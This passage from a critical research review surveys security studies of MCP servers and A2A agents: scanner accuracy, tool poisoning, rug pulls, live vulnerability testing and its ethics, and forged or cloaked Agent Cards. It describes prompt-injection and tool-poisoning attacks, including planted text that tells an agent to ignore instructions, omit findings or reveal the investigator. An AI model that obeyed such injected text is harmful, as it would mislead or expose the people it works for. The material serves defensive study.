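| Unchecked outbound requests (SSRF) | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Excessive permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
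| Tool poisoning | 0% | Not measured | Not calculated |

The last column is the share of servers flagged multiplied by the precision. The scanner flagged 1,373 of the 14,353 servers for unauthenticated exposure, or 9.57%. Since 30 of the 42 findings checked in this class were correct, the corrected figure is 9.57% × 0.71, or about 6.8%. Command injection looks more common than token passthrough in the raw results but is only a third as common after correction. Across all high-severity classes, the share of affected servers falls from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

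"Unauthenticated exposure" covers code that accepts connections on every network interface, switches off authentication, or lets any website read the server's replies. A correct finding shows that the code has such a setting, but a firewall or separate login service may still protect the running server. Only a test of the live server can show whether it is protected.

The corrected figures are rough. Kraishan's 95% interval for exposure runs from 5.4% to 7.9%, but it doesn't account for labelling errors, and one person assigned all the labels. Kraishan used written rules, mixed the classes together and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. Without a second rater, we can't measure how much the results depend on one person's judgement. If another rater had accepted five more of the 42 exposure findings, the estimate would have been 8.0%.

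Missed flaws are a bigger problem. Two of the 120 files without findings contained a real flaw, a rate of 1.7% that Kraishan describes as small. But the scanner examined nearly 250,000 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed flaws in about 4,000, almost as many as its total number of findings. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but both were token passthrough, so the true rate of that flaw may be much higher than 0.54%.

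Users who can't inspect the code often judge a project by its GitHub stars. Kraishan found no correlation between stars and the number of findings. In a model that held code size, age and a few other characteristics constant, a server with 1,000 stars had about one-fifth the odds of a high-severity finding compared with a server with no stars. But popular servers tend to have more code, which raises the odds.

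Kraishan also divided the servers into ten groups by popularity. High-severity findings peaked at 18.6% in the second-lowest group. Half of the scanned servers have no stars, so this group must consist entirely of servers without stars. Kraishan's suggestion that the group has enough visibility to attract users but not reviewers therefore does not hold.

### No tool poisoning detected

The scanner reported no tool poisoning, so its precision cannot be calculated for that category. Kraishan puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.027%, based on zero detections among 14,353 servers.

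That limit is too low, because the scanner could check only the tool definitions it recovered from source code, and it recovered them from just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories (32%). The same calculation for those repositories gives a limit of about 0.09%. This limit covers only wording that the four poisoning patterns match, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or to hide something from the user. The hand-checked sample doesn't show what share of poisoned descriptions those patterns would catch. Still, blatant poisoning like that in Invariant Labs' demonstrations appears to be rare in the registry.

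### Half of the updated servers changed what they advertise

Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote addresses. Silent drift, in which the advertised content changes but the identifiers stay the same, affected 40.6%. For 370 servers (4.2%), the remote address moved to a different host.

These percentages leave out the many servers that have published only one version. Of all 21,643 servers, 21% changed and 1.7% moved. This agrees fairly well with *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which followed the same registry for 89 days up to late July 2026. In that study, about 75% of servers never changed their entry, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

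Most silent drift is also less serious than it sounds. Kraishan counts every reworded description as silent drift, even if the developer only corrected a typo, and 3,242 of the roughly 3,600 affected servers had a reworded description. These descriptions are the registry's summaries, which Bharti notes are limited to 100 characters. They are separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads.

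Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed, but this would be true only for people who install servers on the day they first appear. Bharti found that servers changed less often as they aged. In a group of 5,594 servers, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. Developers probably make many of the early changes to clean up a new entry.

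### What the registry cannot show

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no field for one. Hosts get the definitions from the server itself, so the operator of a remote server can poison a tool's description without changing the registry.

Version numbers don't solve this either. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to respond differently, although no server's recorded version changed.

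The registry shows that a server has moved to a new host, but not why. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists redirection to an attacker's server as one form of rug pull. The registry records the same change when a developer switches hosting companies or moves from a free platform to their own domain. Kraishan expects most of the 370 moves were routine. The registry also ties each name to a GitHub account or a verified domain, so an outsider would normally have to take over one of these before changing the address. To tell a migration from an attack, an investigator would need to find out who controls the new host and whether the developer announced the move.

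Some users may not switch to the new address. A host application that has the old address in its configuration file will keep contacting it, which creates a different risk if the developer abandons that address and someone else acquires it.

### Does drift go with insecure code?

Among 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with those without it. The odds are the number of servers in each group with such a finding divided by the number without one. Kraishan didn't adjust this figure for other differences between the two groups, so those differences could explain some or all of the association.

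Code size is an obvious candidate. In the following invented example, large servers are more likely both to drift and to have a severe finding:

| Group | Servers | With a severe finding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small, no drift | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Small, drift | 200 | 8 (4%) |
| Large, no drift | 200 | 50 (25%) |
| Large, drift | 800 | 200 (25%) |

Drift makes no difference among small servers or among large ones. But when the two groups are combined, 208 of the 1,000 servers with drift have a severe finding, compared with 82 of the 1,000 without. The odds ratio is (208/792) / (82/918) = 2.94.

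A single factor would have to be about this strong to explain the whole result, but several weaker ones could explain it together. In Kraishan's data, larger and older servers were more likely to have severe findings. Servers with many versions have had more chances to change. Remote access is another possible factor, since only remote servers can move to another host. Among servers with no remote address, 9.3% had a severe finding, compared with 12.3% of those using the current HTTP connection and 44.2% of those using an older one called SSE. The severe findings include false alarms, which larger programs are more likely to trigger.

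Kraishan's statistical model included code size, age and popularity but not drift, although adding drift would have been a straightforward test. Kraishan plausibly suggests that careless development causes both drift and weak code, but says the data can't establish a cause. The paper's conclusion that silent drift "triples the odds" is therefore easy to misread as a causal claim. A registry could still use drift to decide which servers to inspect first, even if drift doesn't cause weak code.

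### Two earlier surveys

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,899 servers collected in March 2025, but its security figures come from smaller groups of them. After removing projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, the researchers checked the remaining 583 with SonarQube, a general code analyser. It flagged 42 (7.2%), half of them for exposed credentials.

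They then ran mcp-scan, the forerunner of Snyk Agent Scan, on a random sample of 83 servers and got results for 73. The scanner reported possible tool poisoning in four of the 73 (5.5%). The paper's abstract omits the word "possible", although the paper describes no manual check of the four. Even if all four reports were correct, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%.

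Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, gathered 67,057 entries from six other registries in mid-2025. They looked for flawed code in only four of the six, which are directories that link to code stored elsewhere. Their program, MCPInspect, runs Semgrep and checks whether each flaw lies in a tool's code. It flagged 833 servers, between 1.2% and 4.4% of those in each directory. The total is the sum of the four directories' results, so it may count a server listed in several directories more than once.

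Li and Gao inspected 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37 (90%). They accepted a flaw if a tool's parameter reached a dangerous function unchecked, and did not run an attack. Zha and colleagues, who did run tests, confirmed only 19% of Semgrep's reports. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zha and colleagues counted individual reports, while MCPInspect had linked the flaws to tools. But a flaw is easier to confirm by reading the code than by exploiting it.

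| | Hasan and colleagues | Li and Gao | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | March 2025 | June–July 2025 | August 2026 |
| Servers or entries collected | 1,899 | 67,057 | 21,643 |
| Code analysis | SonarQube, 583 servers | Semgrep, servers from four directories | 31 patterns, 14,353 servers |
| Servers flagged | 42 (7.2%) | 833 (1.2% to 4.4%) | 2,183 (15.2%) |
| Findings confirmed by hand | Not reported | 37 of 41 servers | 165 of 294 findings |

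Kraishan's share is the highest mainly because the patterns cover risky network settings and unpinned dependencies as well as flaws in tool code. But SonarQube flagged more servers for exposed credentials (3.6%) than Kraishan's patterns did for insecure handling of secrets (0.69%). The surveys therefore can't show whether MCP servers became more or less secure between 2025 and 2026.

MCPInspect provides some further evidence on tool poisoning. It found 18 suspicious descriptions in the four directories, mostly from servers built to demonstrate attacks. Five others contained instructions to use another tool by name, which could lead the model to call the wrong server's tool. These results fit Kraishan's finding of zero better than they fit the 5.5% from mcp-scan.

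Li and Gao also checked whether strangers could take over listed servers. They found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. Another 304 links worked only because GitHub redirected them from an old account name to a new one. Anyone who registered the old name and recreated the repository would receive the link's visitors. Kraishan found 2,548 servers with missing repositories in the official registry but did not test whether the account names were available.

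### Pinning, versioned tool definitions and signing

Risky network settings account for most of the corrected high-severity findings, so Kraishan proposes changing the defaults in software development kits, the easiest of the proposals to carry out. By default, a new server would accept only local connections, and authentication would stay on unless the developer deliberately turned it off. The other proposals deal with changes over time.

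Pinning means that the client stores a remote server's host and the hash of each installed package at first use, and warns the user if either changes. Kraishan points out that client developers can add pinning without waiting for the registry. Pinning would reveal a moved host or a replaced package, but not the changes that *ProbeID* found, because a remote server can change while keeping the same address. The *ProbeID* system instead checks how a tool responds before the agent relies on it. In a simulated rug pull, this check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

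Versioned tool definitions would fill the gap in the registry. Kraishan wants each record to include the definitions, so that a client can compare two versions and alert the user to changes. A move to another host would count as a major change that needs the user's consent. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests a public, signed log, similar to those for website certificates, where developers can add new tool definitions but nobody can remove old ones. A client could then check that the definitions it receives match the published ones. This would expose a poisoned description that the operator had not published. However, like the fingerprints of local scanners, it would miss changes made only in the code.

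Such records would also reduce the work of repeated scanning. Bharti calculates that a scanner would check about 39 registry summaries a day if it rechecked only those whose hashes had changed, compared with 2,700 a day if it checked the whole registry weekly. A scanner could handle tool definitions the same way if the registry included them.

With signing, a developer signs each release with a private key, and the client checks the signature against a key it already trusts. This would stop an attacker who takes over an abandoned GitHub account but doesn't have the key. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a signed document that can also list the hosts a server may use, so a client could reject a new host until the publisher signs an updated list. As with Agent Cards, a signature doesn't guarantee behaviour, which *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) stresses for MCP releases. The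 developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version with the same key as the harmless ones.

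## Petrel and Corvus: finding and testing servers exposed to the internet

Unlike Kraishan, who worked only from public records and code, Padilla tested running servers in July 2026, using two open-source programs written for the purpose. Petrel searches public records for MCP servers and checks which ones are live, and Corvus tests those servers for flaws. In four runs, Padilla confirmed that 640 servers were live and tested 414 of them. The work produced 68 security advisories, which are formal reports that describe a flaw to the software's developer. By the time of the paper, in August, 19 were public.

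### Eleven public sources

Petrel's eleven sources are of five kinds:

| Source | What Petrel looks for | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate logs | Hostnames that suggest MCP | Servers with neutral names |
| Code hosts (GitHub, Hugging Face) | MCP projects, and server addresses in their documentation | Private projects |
| Package indexes (npm, PyPI) | MCP packages and their home pages | Servers that nobody has published as packages |
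| MCP directories (Smithery, Glama, PulseMCP) | Servers that someone has listed | Servers meant for internal use |
| Scan databases (Censys, FOFA, Shodan) | Machines whose replies, certificates or names suggest MCP | Servers that the scanning company has not reached |

Certificate logs publish a site's hostname even if the site is only for staff, so a developer can reveal it without meaning to. Hosting platforms often use one certificate for all their customers' subdomains, so the logs don't list those servers individually. Petrel may still find them through GitHub, where it searches project documentation for server addresses. Package indexes are a weaker source because the packages mostly contain local servers that outsiders can't reach.

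The scan databases can reveal a server that nobody has announced. Censys, for example, tries to connect to every address in IPv4, the older and still dominant internet address system. When something answers, Censys sends a second probe to identify its protocol. Most web services respond only to a request that includes the right hostname. Censys therefore also collects hostnames, partly from certificate logs, so Petrel's sources overlap.

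In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such databases are. They looked up 10,000 random addresses and found that 92% of the services listed by Censys were still live, compared with 68% for Shodan and 20% for FOFA. More than a third of FOFA's entries were duplicates. The researchers work at Censys, and they tested internet services in general, not MCP servers. Still, the results cast doubt on Padilla's decision to include FOFA to cover regions that Western scanners neglect. In a sample of 100 hosts in China, FOFA listed 45% and Censys 93%. FOFA does add some coverage, since Censys lacked about 10% of the live services that FOFA listed.

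Padilla reports only combined totals for the eleven sources, so the paper doesn't show which of them are worth the effort of searching.

### From candidate to confirmed server

Petrel first merges duplicates, so a server that appears both on GitHub and in a certificate log counts once. It then attempts the MCP handshake with each remaining address, over both the current HTTP connection and the older SSE one. It counts a server as confirmed if the server completes the handshake. Over the current connection, the server's reply must state its protocol version and features.

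This step removes most of the candidates. On 21 July, for example, it left 464 of 3,948 (12%). Skipping it can greatly inflate a count. Shodan listed about 216,000 devices as running CODESYS, a system for controlling industrial machines, but Durumeric and colleagues found that only about 2,600 of them were. Shodan had identified the devices by their port number and two common words in their replies.

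Padilla's last run was four days before the release of the MCP version that drops the handshake, so anyone repeating the study would also need to send the new discovery request.

### What Corvus sends

Thirteen of Corvus's 34 test modules only examine what a server says about itself, such as its tool descriptions. The other 21 interact with the live server. They include the following tests:

- For rug pulls, Corvus requests the tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. It reports any change that the server did not announce.
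- For SSRF, it gives a tool the internal address where cloud machines obtain login credentials and times the reply.
- For command injection and SQL injection, it puts special characters into the tools' parameters and looks for effects in the reply, its timing or the error messages.
- For path traversal, it asks for files outside the permitted folder and looks for replies of unusual length or text from system files.
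- For weak input checks, it sends malformed messages and looks for errors that reveal internal details.

Harmless behaviour can trigger some of these tests. For example, a legitimate server may change its tools without announcing it. Another test places a tool definition inside a parameter and checks whether the definition appears in a later reply, so a search tool that repeats the user's query could fail.

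Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Suspicious wording alone scores below 40, which keeps it out of the main report. A moderate delay in the reply scores 40 to 70, stronger evidence scores 71 to 84, and direct evidence that code ran scores at least 85. Padilla reviewed findings that scored 70 or more by hand. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and Padilla has not yet measured the precision or recall of any module.

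Padilla sorts the tests into a top ten of MCP weaknesses that is unrelated to OWASP's, though both lists use the codes MCP01 to MCP10. For example, MCP08 means weak authentication in Padilla's list but a lack of logs in OWASP's. Padilla did not run the denial-of-service tests, which try to overload a server.

### From finding to advisory

During the review, Padilla discarded findings that rate limits or other side effects of testing had caused. For the most serious of the rest, Padilla built a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server. Each advisory lists the affected versions, the steps to reproduce the flaw, a severity score and a suggested fix. Padilla submitted the advisories through GitHub, which notifies developers privately, and gave the developers 90 days before publication. A batch of the remaining 49 was due for release in October 2026.

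Padilla describes three of the published cases. In the first, a document-search tool inserted the user's text directly into a database query. Corvus altered the query so that its condition was always true, and the reply became much larger, which is good evidence of SQL injection. Padilla says that nobody read or kept the documents, but the server must have sent the extra rows to the test machine.

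In another case, a server inserted user input into the standing instructions for its language model. Text that Padilla supplied as new instructions appeared word for word in the model's answers. The developer fixed this by neutralising the characters that separated the instructions from the input.

The SSRF case is less convincing. A tool that fetched web addresses took 11.9 seconds to respond, instead of the usual 0.3, when Corvus gave it the address of the cloud credentials service. Padilla concludes that the tool could reach the credentials. But that service normally answers in milliseconds, so a long delay is more typical of a failed connection. The delay suggests that the tool did not block a request to an internal address, which is a flaw, but it does not suggest that an attacker could have obtained credentials.

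Most of the developers were individuals without a security contact. Some fixed the flaw within a day, some did not respond for weeks, and some had abandoned the project although copies of it were still running. Where private reporting wasn't available, Padilla opened an issue in the project's repository. Anyone can read an issue in a public repository, so a detailed one could tip off attackers before a fix exists.

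### What Corvus reported on 414 servers

The number of servers in each class comes from Corvus's modules. A server may appear in several rows.

| Class | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak authentication | 380 | 91.8% |
| Accepts malformed messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection | 38 | 9.2% |
| Weak parameter checks | 31 | 7.5% |
| SSRF | 29 | 7.0% |
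| Manipulated resource addresses | 24 | 5.8% |
| Prompt injection through output | 22 | 5.3% |
| Exposed tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Risky dependencies | 14 | 3.4% |

Excluding authentication, the entries total 275, about four times the number of advisories. Padilla warns that the module counts are estimates, so the count of 68 manually checked vulnerabilities is more reliable. Padilla produced these 68 over about ten weeks, but the four runs span only ten days, so some of the work may predate the first run.

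The 47 servers Padilla lists under tool poisoning can't be compared directly with the registry census, where Kraishan's patterns detected no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers. Kraishan looked for malicious wording in code, while Padilla's category also includes tool lists that changed between two requests and test text that came back in a reply. Padilla doesn't break the 47 down by test, so it's unclear how many had malicious descriptions.

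Padilla also reports 687 tools that run system commands and require no login. The figure deserves caution because it exactly matches the number of services that Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) lists under "system control" in a separate, much larger dataset, and Padilla doesn't explain the match. Censys sorted its services by tool name, and only about 90 had tools whose names literally meant "run command" or something similar. A tool's name also doesn't prove that a command would run. Censys suspects that one server, which advertised database settings and API keys, was a honeypot, a decoy set up to observe attackers.

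### Lacking OAuth is not the same as having no login

Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Padilla later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which is wrong, because a server without OAuth may still require a password-like token or an API key. The third run was the only one in which Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credentials. There were 106 among 464, or 23%.

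Petrel's way of confirming servers also raises the 91.8% figure. A server that follows MCP's login rules refuses requests without a token, and Petrel keeps such a server as a candidate but excludes it from testing. Padilla's measurement of how common OAuth was therefore left out many servers that use it.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 candidates through FOFA and Shodan and confirmed 7,973 as MCP servers with a handshake. In a manual check of 100 confirmed servers, only one was not an MCP server.

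| Login | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.0% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |

By Padilla's measure, 69.5% of these servers lacked OAuth, and well over half of those were fully open. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one let anyone query a company's internal customer database, which held more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

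A server that uses OAuth can still have an insecure login. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 such servers and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, anyone could register a new client and choose any address to receive its login codes. An attacker could register their own address and send a user a link to the service's real login page. If the user approved access, the server would send the code to the attacker. On 72 servers, the approval page did not show where the code would go.

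The researchers selected the 119 servers from the 1,118 that let clients register automatically, leaving out duplicates, servers that didn't work and those that only a company's own staff could use. The 119 are therefore not typical of all 2,428. Automated checks raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 (86%) by hand. Nine flaws received CVE identifiers, so Padilla's comparison of earlier work is wrong to list no disclosures for this study.

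### Servers that were missing three days later

| Run | Date in July 2026 | Candidates | Confirmed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15 | Not recorded | 72 |
| 2 | 18 | 3,485 | 140 |
| 3 | 21 | 3,948 | 464 |
| 4 | 24 | 4,110 | 296 |

Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) did not reappear in the fourth. Padilla infers that developers put servers online briefly and without a security review. Some probably were short-lived experiments. But a server would also be missing from the results if the laptop running it was asleep, its free hosting service had paused it, it took more than ten seconds to connect, or its owner had blocked the scanner. It would also be missing if its owner had added a login, which would make it more secure.

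The other runs suggest that Petrel's results were unstable. Between the second and third runs, the number of candidates rose by 13% while the number of confirmed servers more than tripled. The totals imply that at least 79 of the 140 servers in the second run (56%) were absent from both later runs. The set of exposed servers may really have changed this much within a few days, but differences in how well each run worked probably explain part of the variation.

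Censys is more cautious about declaring a service gone. After a failed scan, it tries again from its other locations over the next 24 hours and removes the service only after 72 hours. It then keeps checking for another 60 days whether the service has returned. A study of how long MCP servers last would need similar repeated checks.

Padilla writes in the introduction that nine critical-rated servers missing from the fourth run had been "remediated or decommissioned", but says more carefully in the results that a server's disappearance can't confirm a fix. Critical-rated servers disappeared less often than the rest, with 9 of 41 missing (22%) compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla suggests that people keep these servers running because they use them for real work.

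### How many servers are exposed?

The surveys of 2025 were small. For the security company Knostic, Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* searched Shodan's data and checked 119 servers by hand, all of which listed their tools without a login. Bitsight and TrendAI, also security companies, counted only servers without access controls. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports Bitsight's count, and TrendAI's is in its *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*. In 2026, GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* gave a preliminary count for one kind of deployment.

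| Survey | Date | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---:|---|
| TrendAI | July 2025 | 492 | Servers without login or encryption |
| TrendAI | A few months later | 1,467 | Exposed servers |
| Goldberg | 2025 | 1,862 | Servers identified through Shodan |
| Bitsight | December 2025 | About 1,000 | Servers without access controls |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | Services that answered an MCP probe |
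| Censys | 6 May 2026 | Over 21,000 | The same |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | Live servers, with or without login |
| GuidePoint Security | June 2026 | Over 2,000 | Open servers of one kind |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 640 | Servers confirmed in four runs |

Exposure has very probably grown since 2025, but the later surveys also searched more widely, so these figures can't be read as a trend. Censys began collecting MCP data only on 24 April 2026, so part of the jump to 21,000 over the next twelve days came from its scanner finding servers that were already exposed.

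The count also depends on whether it measures services or addresses. The 12,520 services Censys found ran on 8,758 addresses, and one address hosted 177 of them. About 43% of the services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other, which suggests many copies of the same software. Another 9% completed the handshake but offered no tools, resources or prompts.

Padilla's 640 servers are only about 3% of Censys's later total, partly because Petrel took at most 500 results per Censys query and relied heavily on names. In Censys's April data, 61.5% of the services were accessible at a bare IP address. Padilla's sample therefore represents servers with recognisable names better than it represents exposed servers in general. None of these counts include remote servers inside company networks or local servers that use stdio.

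Even the protocol version that a scan records can depend on the probe. Censys reports that 89.4% of services used the March 2025 version, which it describes as the latest, although two newer versions had come out by then. During the handshake, a server uses the version the client requests if it supports that version. If Censys's probe requested the March 2025 version, many servers that also supported a newer one would have reported the March 2025 version.

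### Handshakes, attack inputs and consent

*Identifying Vulnerabilities Using Internet-wide Scanning Data* (O'Hare, Macfarlane and Lo) classes the analysis of existing scan data as passive, but somebody else had to contact the target to collect that data. A researcher who uses Censys or Shodan therefore relies on those companies to probe responsibly. *Revealing the black box of device search engine* (2025) set out to examine whether such companies follow ethical guidelines.

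A handshake checks which protocol a public server uses, and any new client would send the same request. A `tools/list` request can reveal more, including how a business works, but it still uses the server as intended. Goldberg and Censys stopped there and never called a tool. Even standard requests carry some risk. Durumeric and colleagues admit that one of Censys's probes triggered a bug in many Juniper routers, although it fully complied with its protocol. Censys paused the scan until Juniper had a fix and its customers had time to install it.

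Sending attack inputs is different because the tester is trying to make somebody else's machine do something its owner did not intend, and can't be sure of the effect in advance. A tool that looks read-only may write to a database, send a message, run up a bill or delete files, as one server in the ToFu study did.

Padilla took several precautions. Petrel and Corvus opened no more than three connections at a time to any domain on the large hosting platforms, Padilla sent only harmless commands and kept no data, and the developers heard about flaws before the public did. But Padilla doesn't report asking any operator for permission. The paper argues that the tests respected people's rights because the servers were publicly reachable without a login and Padilla collected no personal data. The first part of this argument is weak, because an owner who leaves a server open by mistake, as happened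 with the customer database, has not agreed to an attack.

The claim also conflicts with Padilla's own figures. In the third run, 358 of the 464 servers required a credential to use their tools. So at most 282 of the 640 confirmed servers didn't require one, yet Padilla tested 414.

Testers could often have confirmed these flaws more safely by installing the same version in a sandbox and attacking that copy, since the advisories concern software packages, many of them with public code. Only questions about a particular deployment, such as whether it requires a login, need contact with the live server, and a handshake or a tool list can answer many of them. When live contact is necessary, testers can take more care, as Zhou and colleagues did by using their own accounts, stopping once they had confirmed a weakness, and trying complete attacks only in controlled environments.

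Permission also matters legally, because in many countries liability under computer misuse laws depends on whether access was authorised, and a researcher's good intentions may not count as authorisation. According to the PyPI page for *mcp-recon*, another free MCP scanner, users should test only servers they own or have explicit permission to examine, and unauthorised scanning may be illegal. The scanner also does not send requests that would change data. Owners who want outsiders to test their servers can publish rules listing the systems and methods they allow.

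Supporters of unrequested scanning can reply that attackers already scan without permission. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined two weeks of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. The host had received valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses, and other addresses had requested the files in which AI coding assistants store their settings and passwords. As recently as November 2025, decoy MCP servers run by the security company GreyNoise had recorded no attacks specific to MCP, according to *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (mbgsec, 2025).

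Santander Pelaez treats the requests as an attacker's reconnaissance, and the search for password files supports this. The handshakes alone are ambiguous because researchers' scanners send them too, which is a good reason for researchers to identify themselves. Censys, for example, scans from addresses that lead to a page with its name, purpose and contact details, and it stops scanning networks whose owners object.

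### OSINT toolkits that an agent can operate

Petrel looks for MCP servers across the internet. A company that wants to examine its own systems, or a supplier's, can use a general OSINT toolkit. Some of these now work with agents, including the open-source OpenOSINT. Its entry in Glama's directory lists 21 tools, which look up domains, email addresses, usernames and leaked passwords, and query services such as Shodan, Censys and GitHub. A person can run the tools directly or describe a target in plain language and have a model pick the tools, using each result to decide on the next step. OpenOSINT is also an MCP server, so other agents can use it.

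Similar tools are appearing elsewhere. Censys offers an MCP server that lets agents search its data, and Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, describes open-source skill files with instructions for agents on how to investigate.

Suppose a company is considering a supplier's agent service, which includes a remote MCP server. Several kinds of record could help:

| Check | What it may reveal | What it can't establish |
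|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | When the domain was registered and through which company | The owner's identity, if the record hides it |
| Domain name records (DNS) | Where the service is hosted, and which other companies handle its email or web traffic | Who is responsible for the server on a shared platform |
| Certificate logs | Other hostnames, such as a forgotten test server | Whether those hosts are still running |
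| Scan databases | Open ports, software versions and perhaps tool names | Whether the record is current, or a tool works as its name suggests |
| Code search | Published code or accidentally leaked keys | Whether the live server runs that code |

Such records are most useful in combination. If a server claims to belong to a well-known bank but its domain was registered last week and it runs on a free hosting platform, the company should investigate before connecting. For the 370 servers in Kraishan's census that moved to a new host, the same checks could show whether the old and new domains have anything in common. The records reveal almost nothing about the agent itself, such as which model it uses, what its instructions are, what data it can read or whether it asks a person before it acts. A clean record doesn't rule out a malicious tool.

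When an agent selects the tools, passive research can easily become active. Even a simple domain lookup may reach a name server that the target runs. Glama's *Penetration Testing* lists an OSINT toolkit that offers 16 passive checks and 4 helper tools by default, and adds 5 more tools only if the user explicitly allows active checks. This is sensible because an agent permitted to "investigate" a supplier might otherwise start to probe its servers. PyPI's *OpenOSINT* page restricts the software to legal and authorised use and makes the user responsible for compliance.

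OpenOSINT's developers say that invented tool results are "structurally impossible", because the program runs each tool and passes the real output to the model (PyPI). The model can still misread a genuine result or add a false claim to its report, so investigators should keep the original records and check important statements against them.

Genuine output also carries a risk of prompt injection, because the target of an investigation may have written it. A company controls the text on its web pages, in its code repositories and in some of its domain records. An MCP server's operator writes the tool descriptions that Censys collects. A dishonest supplier could add text to any of these that tells the agent to omit a finding or to make a lookup that would reveal who is investigating. That text might stay in a scan database for weeks and then reach an agent that never contacted the supplier's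 server.

The damage depends on the agent's other tools. If it can also read the investigator's private files and send messages, it meets all three conditions for a data leak that Invariant Labs' toxic flow analysis checks for. Running the OSINT agent separately from email and internal documents removes two of them. Limits outside the model also help, because injected text can't override them. For example, another server in Glama's list enforces a fixed set of targets, removes secrets and logs every scan. Neither measure stops injected text from distorting the report, so a person still has to compare the report with the records.

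## Cisco A2A Scanner: checking agents that take work from other agents

A company that hands a task to another firm's agent can usually only read the Agent Card, contact the agent's address and examine the results. Cisco's free A2A Scanner checks the card and the address, and the source code if the user has it. Many failures appear only while the agents are working.

### What can go wrong in an exchange

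Suppose a company's planning agent needs another agent to check invoices. In *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who publishes a forged card on a domain that resembles a real supplier's. If the planning agent trusts the card, it sends the invoices to the attacker. An attacker can also break into the supplier's real domain and alter the genuine card. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) consider this more serious because the company may already have approved that domain.

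Models are poor at spotting such forgeries. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on picking out one genuine card from among ten altered copies. On average, they failed about 82% of the time, only slightly better than the 91% expected from random guessing. A card's wording is easy to copy, so a known address or a signature from a trusted key is much better evidence that the card is genuine.

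A card can also come from the right company but list only harmless skills when the agent's code does more. Li and colleagues call this capability cloaking, and checking the card can't reveal the skills it leaves out. When they placed one such agent in each of three otherwise honest systems, the systems' scores on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for travel, 0.87 to 0.60 for healthcare and 0.96 to 0.75 for finance.

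Further problems can arise once the agents start to exchange tasks:

- In a replay attack, someone captures a valid request and sends it again. A server without protection might pay the same invoice twice.
- An attacker can open many tasks that wait for more input and never supply it, or make agents pass work around in a circle. Both use up the server's capacity.
- A request can point the remote agent to a file on an internal network, which is a form of SSRF.
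- A malicious agent can return a report that contains a script, which may run when the user's browser displays the report.

Li and colleagues tested all of these except replay on a demonstration system built from the official A2A sample code, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. Every attack succeeded every time. Sample code usually has fewer protections than a commercial product. The researchers also counted the script attack as successful once the marked report reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran the script. Adding NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a general filter for AI applications, cut the success rate of the internal-file attack to between 23% and 48%, but the script attack still succeeded at least 91% of the time.

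### Eleven flaws in the specification

Some problems remain even if every agent follows the A2A rules. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in version 1.0 of the specification. They assumed that all parties, including the attacker, follow every requirement and recommendation and turn on every optional protection, such as signed cards, so all 11 flaws they found come from the specification itself. They did not test any implementations.

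Their program treats the protocol as a state machine, a map of the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another:

1. A language model converts the specification into 929 formal statements and checks each against the original text.
2. The program keeps the 283 statements that describe states or changes of state. From these it builds a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, which runs from finding an agent to finishing a task.
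3. A model searches the map for dangerous paths, such as a sensitive step with no check of the caller's rights.
4. The model then tries to disprove each suspected flaw. It retraces the path, looks for a rule that forbids it and checks whether the missing protection appears elsewhere in the specification.
5. Three of the researchers review the flaws that remain.

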